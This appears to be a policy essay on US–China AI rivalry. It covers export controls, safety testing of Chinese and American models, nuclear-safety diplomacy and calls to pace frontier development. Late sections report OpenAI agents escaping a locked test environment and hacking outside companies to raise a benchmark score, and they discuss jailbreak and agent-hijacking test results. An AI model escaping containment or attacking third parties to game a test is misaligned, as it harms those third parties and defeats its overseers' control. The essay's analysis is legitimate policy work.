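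In The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and the independent researcher Kristy Loke write that most of the Chinese government's influential advisers doubt that AGI is near, and that the country's leaders have not made AGI a national goal. Beijing wants companies to use AI throughout the economy, so that China depends less on cheap exports. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found no sign of a vast state project to build AGI.

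Chinese spending is consistent with this. Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, or roughly $18 billion a year. Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion in 2025, and the four largest American cloud companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. However, low spending does not prove low ambition, since Chan says American chip controls and a shortage of capital limit what Chinese laboratories can buy.

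The Transformer article is based on *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), in which Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors study lobbying. In 2017, OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun a vast AGI project and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that the story "was just being used as a sales pitch". In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting innovations such as facial recognition could make America fall behind China.

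The example most relevant to testing comes from the debate over SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz urged people to oppose the bill, saying it would "let China take the lead on AI". We don't know whether this argument changed any votes, or whether the bill would have made the largest developers do more than they already did voluntarily.

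*Against racing to AGI* (2025) also doubts that a race to AGI has begun, and says OpenAI has cited competition with China to argue against restrictions on training with copyrighted material. Such restrictions would cost OpenAI money but have little to do with alignment. These sources aren't fully independent, because two of Rendall's co-authors wrote *Against racing to AGI*, and Rendall and colleagues rely partly on Ó hÉigeartaigh's work for their account of China.

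This research shows more about how companies lobby than about why they change their testing. A company could cite the threat from China to defeat a law without changing how it tests its models.

### A race that people only believe in

Ó hÉigeartaigh accepts that an imagined race can still change how American companies and officials behave. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he warns that describing AI as too powerful for a rival to possess may encourage developers to cut corners. Interstate tension could therefore reduce safety even if his argument is right, since he mainly disputes the idea that the United States has no choice.

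The belief has influenced governments. Transformer reports that officials under President Biden feared China would build AGI first and gain a lasting advantage, and that they limited China's access to advanced chips while still requiring American companies to report on safety.

Talk of a race may affect safety work in China too. Samm Sacks of New America was at a conference in Shanghai when the Trump administration published its AI plan. At one meeting there, a Chinese participant said the plan's opening line about a race made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. This is only one remark, but it suggests how an imagined race could weaken safety on both sides.

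### Are Chinese companies close enough to matter?

Another reply is that China's developers may be racing even if its government isn't. Alibaba's chief executive has called AGI the company's main objective, according to a Bloomberg headline that Amadori and colleagues cite. The leaders of DeepSeek and Zhipu have also said they want to build AGI.

Chinese AI developers are not far behind American ones. Modern Diplomacy's *AI Sovereignty and the New Cold War* roughly estimates that DeepSeek's V4 model trailed its closest American equivalent by three to six months in April 2026. *The Great AI Game*, published by the Austrian international affairs institute oiip, says that models anyone can download have repeatedly caught up with the frontier within months. An article published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, predicts that Chinese laboratories would follow closely if an American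 one built superintelligence.

This weakens the claim that American companies have only each other to fear. An Anthropic executive who thinks a Chinese company is four months behind has a reason to worry about a two-month delay, but that reason may be purely commercial. According to the Lowy Institute article, Chinese models have customers abroad, sometimes including American technology companies. Anthropic could lose those customers to a cheap Chinese model even if the two governments were close allies.

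We would need evidence to blame interstate tension for any cuts to safety work, either that companies respond more strongly to a Chinese rival than to an equally capable American one, or that they rush because their government is afraid. The small capability gap between Chinese and American developers is not evidence of either.

### How to separate the two causes

OpenAI added its clause twelve weeks after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that alarmed US officials, so the release may have prompted it. But Anthropic had already widened its own exception for cases where competitors are careless in October 2024, before R1 and before President Trump returned to office. The idea therefore predates the events of 2025, though they might have made it more attractive, and US relations with China were already poor in 2024.

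Coincidences in timing are also easy to find. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Every day in that period fell within about three weeks of a new version, so any summit or new tariff would have seemed to come just before or after a change. A convincing study would choose the international events before looking at the companies' dates and compare many companies over several years.

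The second approach is to compare companies that depend on defence contracts with companies that don't. Suppose that, after a crisis with China, military suppliers cut their testing from 30 days to 20, while other companies cut theirs from 30 to 25. The five-day cut common to both groups might be due to commercial competition or better tests. The suppliers' extra five-day cut would point to government pressure, as long as both groups would otherwise have cut testing by the same amount.

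That comparison is difficult because there are only a few frontier developers, and the Pentagon's agreements with eight AI companies leave few of them without military ties. Companies also choose whether to seek defence work, and those that do may have cared less about safety from the start. Anthropic's sudden loss of military business in 2026 could serve as a small experiment, but the government acted against the company in the same month that version 3.0 appeared, and one company's behaviour can't settle the question.

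A better test might measure how long a company tests its next model after a competitor's launch, comparing Chinese and American launches of models that are about equally good and equally threatening to the company's sales. If the company cut testing by the same amount in both cases, ordinary competition would explain the result. If it cut testing more after the Chinese launch, hostility between the countries would be a plausible reason. Researchers would need internal records to do this well, because the public usually learns when a model is released but not when the company finished building it.

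Williams and Freund did not attempt any of these tests because they were comparing two versions of one company's policy. According to Transformer, *When the Chips Are Down* studies lobbying and rhetoric. That research can show who benefits from the story about competition with China, but it can't measure the story's effect on safety testing.

The new policies may eventually produce better evidence. OpenAI has promised to announce publicly if it adjusts its safeguards because of another developer, and the announcement would probably reveal which developer. If Anthropic goes ahead with a dangerous model on the grounds that others are just as dangerous, it must compare its abilities and safeguards with those of "relevant competitors". It may redact parts of the public version, but outside reviewers and at least 200 employees would still see which companies it meant.

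## Do export controls leave more room for safety, or less?

One of Anthropic's promises to delay a dangerous model applies only while the company has a significant lead over its competitors. The United States tries to give its developers a lead over China through export controls, which limit the sale of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. Supporters say a longer lead gives American developers time to be careful. Critics say the controls make relations more hostile and Chinese developers less careful. If so, the controls could reduce safety in both countries.

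### What the controls cover

Large AI models need thousands of specialised chips, and American companies design the best ones. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales to China of AI chips above a set performance level, and of the equipment needed to make them. The rules also apply to some products that foreign companies make with American technology. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a mid-2025 Cairo Review essay by the technology analyst Paul Triolo, lists the main measures up to that point.

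| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First broad limits on AI chips and chip-making equipment | Tighter |
| October 2023 | New performance thresholds that cover more chips | Tighter |
| December 2024 | More equipment covered, and many more Chinese companies on a trade blacklist | Tighter |
| January 2025 | A worldwide scheme to keep chips from reaching China through other countries | Tighter, but withdrawn in May |
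| April 2025 | A ban on selling Nvidia's H20 chip to China | Tighter |
| July 2025 | Nvidia says the government will license H20 sales again | Looser |
| December 2025 | President Trump agrees to sales of the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers | Looser |
| November 2026 | The Commerce Department tightens access in the week of the Trump–Xi summit | Tighter |

Nvidia had designed the H20 chip to fall within the earlier limits. Chinese companies used it mostly to run finished models, so the ban threatened both their research and their ability to serve customers.

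Chinese developers also get around the controls, sometimes legally. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), an essay on competition with China, describes two routes, smuggling chips and renting access to them. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Renting is possible because American law covers the sale of chips but not their remote use, and Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their best models in data centres in Southeast Asia. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to close that loophole, but by May the Senate had not passed the bill. The White House science adviser has also alleged that the Chinese developer Moonshot had access to restricted Nvidia chips, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

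Despite these evasions, China has far less computing power than the United States. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. The controls can't explain the whole difference, since Chinese companies also have less money to spend. The figures count chips by location, so a chip that Alibaba rents in Malaysia doesn't count as Chinese.

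### A lead to spend on safety

Anthropic argues that a close race between American and Chinese developers would be dangerous because companies in both countries would feel more pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. It thinks the United States might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if the country tightened its export controls and stopped Chinese companies from copying American models. Anthropic also expects China to be more willing to engage on safety if America is well ahead.

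Armstrong and colleagues' race model supports the first part of this argument. When two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals the capability gap divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If enmity is 0.5 and the gap widens from 0.2 to 0.4, the leader's safety level rises from 0.4 to 0.8.

Anthropic would also gain commercially from tighter controls, since it competes with Chinese developers and accuses them of copying its models. The company would therefore have reason to want the controls even if it never used the extra time for testing, though that doesn't make its argument wrong.

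A lead makes AI safer only if the leading developer gives up some of it to work on safety. A company that is 12 months ahead and adds three months of testing may be only nine months ahead afterwards. Anthropic's essay doesn't say when American developers should start making that trade. Anthropic hopes the lead will keep growing, and the essay describes the competition as a contest with no finish line. It recommends closing loopholes in the controls, stopping the copying and exporting more American AI, none of which would require American developers to test for longer.

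### How long is the lead?

Most recent estimates compare closed models with open-weight ones. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that anyone can download, run and alter it. Raschka (2026) calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind closed models on 3 December. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the general gap at about four months in September.

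The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that the best open-weight model matches the scores closed models reached six to seven months earlier. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated a gap of four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

Raschka measures how far an open-weight model trails closed ones by finding the first day a public closed model scored as high on the same set of tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights. The gap has grown by a day every day since and will keep growing until someone releases a better open-weight model.

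These figures compare individual models, so they don't measure the gap between the United States and China. Even the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, roughly three months further back than Kimi. The estimates also leave out important models on both sides. Anthropic says that Chinese developers are starting to keep their best models closed, so China could be closer than Kimi's score implies. American companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, so China could also be further behind.

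*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), compares the two countries more directly. It found that the Chinese model, released in June, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December. That suggests a gap of around six months at the time, though CAISI could test only the Chinese models it could obtain.

If the lead is really between three and seven months, that is well short of the 12 to 24 months Anthropic wants, and a single three-month test could use up most of it. Nobody knows how long the lead would be without export controls. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks the controls have slowed China in the near term, but points out that Chinese developers have stayed close. He attributes this to more efficient models, smuggled chips, overseas data centres and copying, among other things.

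### Have American developers used it?

The best example of a company using a lead for safety is Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026. According to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026), Mythos Preview was the first AI model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own. Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations that defend important software. They found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before attackers had anything comparable. By mid-August the Chinese company Z.ai had launched GLM-5.3, which has similar abilities and weak safeguards, so the defenders had a head start of about four months.

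If a comparable Chinese model had been free to download in April, restricting Mythos would have protected almost nobody. The lead over Chinese models therefore made the precaution worthwhile, as supporters of export controls would predict. But the protection was incomplete, because finding a flaw doesn't fix it on every computer. Bogaart and colleagues describe a test in which GLM-5.3 studied patches for the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users, and built working attacks on six versions for about $1,000 each.

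The Mythos release was also a precaution against misuse by other people. We can't infer from it whether Anthropic spent longer checking that the model itself pursued the right goals.

The larger difficulty is that companies decide how long to test, and a US lead over China does not give any one company a lead over its US rivals. In CAISI's July results, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 41% and 38% on a test of building cyberattacks, compared with 21% for the Chinese model GLM-5.2. If Anthropic had delayed Opus 4.8 by two months, OpenAI would have been the first to benefit. Anthropic's promise to delay also would not apply if OpenAI were two months behind, even if China were two years behind.

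Export controls don't widen the gap between American companies, but they could still help by making it less risky for the government to slow all of those companies down at once. A rule that delayed every American developer by three months would erase a three-month lead over China, but would only shorten an 18-month lead to 15 months.

This is the strongest version of the case for controls, but it depends on a government that is willing to use the time for safety. An official who shares Trump's reluctance to add guardrails could want to protect an 18-month lead just as much as a three-month one. But California passed its transparency law when the gap was only a few months, so some regulation can pass without a long lead.

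### What the controls may cost

Triolo thinks the controls make AI more dangerous. He argues that global safety rules can't work without China, and that American policy has pushed China away. The United States has blacklisted several leading Chinese AI organisations, which makes it harder for them to attend international conferences. He also fears that China might act against Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made, if it believed that American companies were about to build artificial general intelligence with those chips.

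Triolo's prediction that the controls would prevent any progress on safety was too pessimistic. In September 2026, while many restrictions were still in place, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. Technical exchange hasn't ended either. Triolo describes a 2025 meeting in Singapore where Chinese safety researchers met people from OpenAI, Anthropic and several governments, though none of the leading Chinese developers came.

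The controls have clearly increased China's determination to do without American chips. Its latest Five-Year Plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome the controls, according to Chan. Chinese chips made up 41% of the country's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia alone had at least 90% before 2023. Chan expects the controls to slow China in the near term but perhaps to speed up its chip industry later. Anthropic disagrees, noting that China was already investing heavily in chips before the controls began, and citing an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Both could be right if Huawei is growing quickly from a very low base. In that case the controls would gain time now but reduce influence over China later.

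In the race model, higher enmity can cancel the benefit of a longer lead. If controls doubled the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 but also raised enmity from 0.5 to 1, the leader's safety would stay at 0.4. If enmity rose only to 0.75, safety would improve to 0.53. Controls would therefore improve safety in this model only if they increased the lead by a larger proportion than enmity. Nobody has measured either effect for AI, so the model can't be used to settle the argument. Partly successful controls may also be the worst result, because a rival that is behind but can still catch up has the most reason to gamble.

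Critics also worry that a shortage of chips leads Chinese companies to do less safety testing, since a chip running safety tests can't be used to train a model or serve customers. This is plausible. Chan describes in detail how Chinese developers save computing power, but he gives no example of one cutting a safety test to do so.

A lack of money could explain sparse testing just as well as a lack of chips. Scott Alexander estimates that safety tests would cost a large company $25 million, about a quarter of Z.ai's 2025 revenue, which CAISI gives as $105 million. But by July 2026 investors valued Z.ai at $65 billion, so it could probably have paid for more tests. *Red Lines* (2026) counts at least seven Chinese developers with highly capable models. Researchers could compare those that have plenty of chips with those that don't, but only if the companies revealed how much they test.

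Controls may also encourage Chinese companies to publish their models' weights. A company without enough chips to serve customers around the world can let them run its model on their own chips. Chan says that Chinese companies focus on getting people to use their models, often by giving them away, partly because they have limited computing power and capital. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) instead sees a state-backed strategy to make other countries dependent on China. Publishing the weights matters for safety because users can then remove the safeguards, and the developer can't take the model back.

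### How carefully do Chinese developers test?

In 2025 only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results, according to Anthropic, and none had disclosed tests of whether their models would help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Some may have run tests without publishing them. When Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, it reported how well the model wrote code but gave no results for cyberattacks, resistance to hijacking or safeguards.

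CAISI tested all of these itself by downloading the weights and running the model on its own servers.

| Test | Result for GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|
| 30 plainly malicious requests about hacking | Refused most, even with publicly known tricks for getting round safeguards |
| 10 tasks that involved building a cyberattack step by step | Never refused |
| Sensitive questions about biology | Answered more often than American models, but less often than other Chinese ones |
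| 31 publicly known ways of hijacking an AI agent | None succeeded |

These results are more mixed than Anthropic's description of Chinese models suggests. An earlier DeepSeek model complied with 94% of malicious requests when a tester used a common trick, compared with 8% for American models. GLM-5.2 did much better on a similar test.

The comparison with American models is not quite fair to Z.ai. CAISI tested those models as the public uses them, with their developers' extra filters, but tested GLM-5.2 without any filters that Z.ai may add to its own service. This is still a realistic test of an open-weight model, since a criminal would download the weights and avoid those filters. The biology test also measured whether answers were detailed but not whether they were correct, so a model that gave detailed but useless instructions would look dangerous.

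A government competing with China may also choose tests that make Chinese models look bad. In an evaluation of an earlier Moonshot model, CAISI included a "CCP alignment score", which measures agreement with the Chinese Communist Party rather than alignment in the sense used here. Working with an ally gives some protection against this. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a joint test of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July, before the company published the weights. The evaluators asked the model to attack a simulated company network in 32 steps. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. The evaluators called the results preliminary, and nobody was defending the simulated network.

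Such tests can show that a model is capable or easy to misuse, but not how long its developer tested it, or whether the developer would have tested more if relations with America had been better. The House Homeland Security Committee adds that ordinary evaluations may miss some of the ways Chinese models behave differently, though that could be equally true of American models.

Z.ai was more careful with its next model, GLM-5.3. It published the model's scores on two hacking tests and held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners evaluated it, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A company racing at all costs would have skipped this delay, but two weeks may have been too short. In simulated attacks by Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against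 Claude. Anthropic sells a competing product, but anyone can download GLM-5.3 and test its safeguards themselves.

### What Moonshot took out

The clearest example of a Chinese developer accepting a worse score for safety is Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. During training, Moonshot noticed that the model was getting better at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the later stage, when the model learns by trial and error. Moonshot removed both but kept ordinary coding tasks.

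Moonshot then measured the difference on its own test, in which a model must use a recently disclosed flaw to take control of software such as the Linux kernel. A similar version trained with the material solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, while the released version solved 81%, so the failure rate doubled. The cuts left Kimi in second place, behind a rival open-weight model from DeepSeek that scored 85.7% and that Kimi would otherwise have beaten (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

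Removing the hacking material doesn't seem to have badly damaged the skills that most customers pay for. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a demanding coding test, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. Race models give little reason to expect competition to eliminate a safeguard that sacrifices so little performance. A better test of Moonshot's caution would be whether it removes a dangerous ability when doing so makes the model worse at ordinary work.

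Moonshot limited the increase in danger, but the released model is still far more dangerous than its predecessor, Kimi K3, which solved 33.3% of the same tasks.

It is unclear what part interstate tension played in Moonshot's decision to curb the hacking ability of its new Kimi model. Moonshot was under American pressure over its chips, which gave it a reason to look responsible. China's government had also proposed export controls a week earlier. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the draft would ban exports of AI tools that generate malware and restrict those that help to find software flaws, because foreigners could use them against Chinese infrastructure, defence companies and government systems. A week is probably too short to retrain a large model, so the draft is unlikely to have caused the change unless Moonshot knew about it in advance.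 But the draft is an example of a government proposing a safety rule because it feared foreign attack.

Moonshot gave a different reason, saying that the models it publishes should not advance "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". American closed models set that frontier, so Moonshot's rule allows it to publish more dangerous weights whenever American companies release more dangerous models. Yet unlike Anthropic, which can block people who misuse Claude, Moonshot can't block anyone who has already downloaded Kimi. If the United States had the 12-month lead that Anthropic wants, Chinese models would be less capable at any given time, but Moonshot's rule might never require it to remove anything.

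## Has diplomacy between rivals made dangerous technology safer?

Moonshot decides what to remove from its models by looking at what American companies release, and OpenAI and Anthropic tie some of their precautions to what competitors do. If each side's caution depends on the other's, an agreement between governments could make both sides more careful at the same time. The United States has tried to make rivals' nuclear weapons safer, sometimes when relations with them were very bad.

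### Locks for an enemy's warheads

A permissive action link is a lock that stops anyone from arming a nuclear warhead without the right code. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered these locks for American weapons in Europe. An unlocked Soviet warhead also endangered Americans, so the United States had a selfish reason to want the Soviet Union to copy the idea. That December, about two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described the locks in a public speech.

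| Case | Had relations improved first? | What the United States shared | What measurably changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1962 | Barely, since the missile crisis had only just ended | The idea of coded locks | Nothing that historians can firmly trace to the American hint |
| Former Soviet states, from 1991 | Yes, the Cold War was over | Money, equipment and expertise | Three countries gave up all their warheads, and Russia took thousands out of service |
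| China, 1990s | Partly, until spying allegations in 1999 | Methods for guarding nuclear material, but not advanced locks | A joint demonstration in 1998, after which the exchanges collapsed |

In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), Jeffrey Ding compares cases like these and argues that whether rivals can help each other with safety depends on the technology as well as the politics. A government can share a simple safety idea just by describing it, even to an enemy. For a complex safety system, experts from both countries have to work together and share know-how that is hard to write down. Working together this way could expose weapon secrets, so the scientists need to trust each other.

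The Soviet Union later put locks on its own weapons. It might have done so anyway, because its leaders also feared losing control of them.

American help after the Cold War had much clearer results. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, it left more than 3,000 long-range nuclear warheads in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. Congress created a programme, usually called Nunn–Lugar after two senators, that paid to move or dismantle weapons and to guard nuclear material. All three countries were free of nuclear weapons by the end of 1996. Over two decades the programme helped take more than 7,500 warheads out of service. Arms treaties already required many of these cuts, but Russia was nearly bankrupt and might have made them late or carelessly. Nobody can know how many thefts or accidents the programme prevented.

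In this case, better relations made the safety work possible, and the work suffered when relations broke down. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, and by the end of that year it had told the United States that most joint security work at its nuclear sites would stop.

If Ding is right, sharing the two kinds of AI safety knowledge requires different amounts of goodwill. An American laboratory could publish a test for dangerous biological knowledge, and a Chinese company could use it without contacting the laboratory. Checking whether a model's training has gone wrong may require access to the model, its training data and its developers.

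### What hostility does to joint research

Economists and political scientists have measured how tension affects exchange between American and Chinese scientists. In 2018 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) began investigating researchers who might have hidden foreign ties, and the Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that it ended in 2022.

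Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of US–China Tensions on US Science*, followed more than 113,000 American life scientists from 2010 to 2021. After the NIH investigations began, those who had worked with colleagues in China became less productive than those who had worked with colleagues in other foreign countries. The gap was larger when the researchers counted citations as well as papers, and in fields where joint work with China had been common. The comparison is useful because covid disrupted both groups, though it isn't perfect, since China closed its borders more tightly than most countries.

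Chinese science suffered too. *Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Coauthors?* (Aghion et al., 2023) found that average paper quality fell among Chinese researchers who had previously worked with Americans. In *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), a survey of about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent in the United States, 72% said they did not feel safe as academic researchers, though people who felt threatened may have been more likely to answer.

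None of these studies looked at AI safety, a small field that publishes much of its work online. But governments have also restricted access to AI models. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including the company's foreign employees, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). Anthropic withdrew both models from all its customers. An order like that would keep a foreign safety researcher at Anthropic from testing the company's best model, even if it helped protect the model from spies.

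### What the two governments have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had already adopted this policy, so only China's affirmation was new. The statement included no inspections and covered only one use of AI, not how developers test or train their models.

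Unofficial talks have gone further, at least in writing. In Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists jointly proposed limits on AI systems, including a ban on copying or improving themselves without human approval. The scientists can't bind their governments, but they can agree on technical terms before diplomats need them.

Relations improved in 2026. In May Trump and Xi agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", a Chinese phrase that the White House adopted, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026). By July officials were planning AI talks for September, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading the American side. The analyst Paul Triolo expected the two sides to try to settle basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly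 set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*.

Xi's state visit to Washington that month produced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) dates the next round to November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' statements side by side, and their wording is almost identical, except that Trump prefers the term "Super Intelligence". The quoted sentences commit the countries to exchange views and open a channel, but they include no definition of an incident and no request that developers change anything.

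New Vision's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026) called the meeting "short on breakthroughs". The presidents also seemed to disagree about the danger of AI. According to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), Trump had repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said it must develop under human control. In November they extended the principle of human involvement to military decisions more generally.

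The sequence looks a little like the Russian case, with safety talks following a thaw. But AI agents had also broken into outside companies in the summer of 2026, and both governments might have wanted a way to report incidents even if relations had stayed bad. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, while they were still rivals.

A direct line between the American and Chinese governments could still be useful. If an escaped American AI agent attacked a Chinese power company, Beijing might think the attack was deliberate, and a quick call could prevent retaliation. That would reduce the harm from an AI failure but wouldn't make the failure less likely. None of the commitments the two governments have announced requires companies to spend more time testing their models.

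### The call to pace the frontier

People inside the AI companies called for something stronger. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI paused its model training. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

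A week after the disclosure, more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signatories wanted to be able to slow down if that ever became necessary. Someone who thought a slowdown would be premature could still sign.

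In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the time had come to pace frontier AI development, for two reasons. First, AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, so progress had sped up sharply since the summer. Second, the OpenAI agents had worked together on attacks that nobody had requested, and Amodei feared that a similar swarm could take over much of the internet within six to 12 months. He thought an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

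Pacing, as Amodei uses the word, means taking enough time to align and safeguard each model, without halting training altogether. The plan has three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, so that they can check training as well as finished models. Anthropic committed to this on its own.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government help, since it may otherwise be illegal for competitors to coordinate.
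3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, with some way of verifying compliance.

China comes last in the list of steps, though Amodei says they needn't happen strictly in order. In November, he welcomed the incident channel and again urged coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls" (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). He also proposed a legal speed limit to stop AI from improving itself without adequate human control. OpenAI wants pacing too, according to Mowshowitz (2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

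### Who gains from slowing down?

One objection to Amodei's proposal to slow the race is that he has too much to gain from it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race to the bottom is dangerous but doubts that the industry should police itself, and notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when Amodei made the proposal. Other critics fear that government limits would mainly protect the largest companies from newcomers.

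Chinese researchers had raised the same suspicion in June, when Anthropic first suggested that the world should have the option of a pause. Researchers at Fudan University pointed out that the company had filed confidentially to go public three days before the suggestion and released two more powerful models five days after it. Anthropic had offered only a vague willingness to slow its own work. Its promise to admit evaluators partly answers the suspicion. But admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than pausing, and a company that wanted to look responsible before selling shares would also have made the promise.

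A company's motive for proposing a rule matters less if the rule is good. A speed limit that an independent body enforced on every developer would reduce risk even if Anthropic had proposed it to please investors. Motive matters more if the companies write the limit themselves, because they could choose one that hurts only their smaller rivals.

The other main objection is that states won't cooperate. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, supports the warning but thinks China is unlikely to join a pause and is interested in safeguards largely as a way to reduce the American lead. The Fudan researchers say much the same about the United States. They argue that major states treat fast AI development as a matter of national security, and that a call for a pause could become a tool in their competition. They also note that Anthropic reportedly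 had engineers helping the National Security Agency plan cyberattacks.

The September summit, held after these papers came out, is weak evidence against them. China did agree to talk, but it gives up very little by doing so. Amodei also asks China to slow down while the United States restricts its access to chips, which Beijing could see as an offer to stay permanently behind.

### When can rivals slow down together?

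In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh ask whether two selfish competitors could avoid getting ahead of safety knowledge without a government to force them. In their model, each firm chooses how fast to develop, from not at all to full speed. Safety knowledge advances at its own steady rate, slower than full speed. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays level with safety knowledge. If it gets ahead, a disaster becomes possible, which would end both firms' profits. Racing means developing at full speed, and pacing means staying level with safety knowledge.

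Suppose safety advances at half of full speed. Each unit of a firm's own progress raises its profit by 2, and each unit of its rival's progress lowers it by 1. If both firms race, each makes an extra half-unit of progress per period, so each firm's profit grows faster by ½ × (2 − 1) = 0.5. If the rate of disaster beyond the safe level is below 0.5 per period, racing together leaves both firms better off than pacing together, and no agreement to pace will last.

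A firm that holds back while its rival races gives up ½ × 2 = 1. Once the disaster rate is above 1, holding back is worth that loss for a while, so permanent racing is no longer stable, but pacing is. When the rate is between 0.5 and 1, either pattern can last. Both firms would be better off pacing, but a firm that expects its rival to race will race too.

Diplomacy could matter most in this middle range, because it can change what each side expects. Outside the range, a friendly summit would change little. Governments don't know which range they are in, and a government that thinks AI is fairly safe will act as if it were in the lowest range.

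Surprisingly, the model implies that pacing becomes possible at lower levels of danger when a rival's progress hurts more. This is because each side then gains less if both race. If the harm is 1.5 instead of 1, for example, the lower cutoff falls to ½ × (2 − 1.5) = 0.25, while the upper one stays at 1.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* reaches a less reassuring result for two states that each choose once between pausing and racing, where racing lowers safety to 85%. The states need less fear of disaster to pause together when winning brings a smaller advantage, and that advantage depends partly on hostility. The two results differ because a state in this model can win by cheating before its rival reacts, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms see each other speed up and respond at once. So hostility does less damage to an agreement when rivals can see each other cheat.

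Real developers can hide their progress, since they often use AI models internally for months before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh add a detection delay to their model. If safety advances at half of full speed and a firm can hide its work for six months, it gains three months of full-speed progress by cheating. In the middle range, pacing may then survive only if the delay is short enough. Outside evaluators of the kind Amodei wants would shorten the delay.

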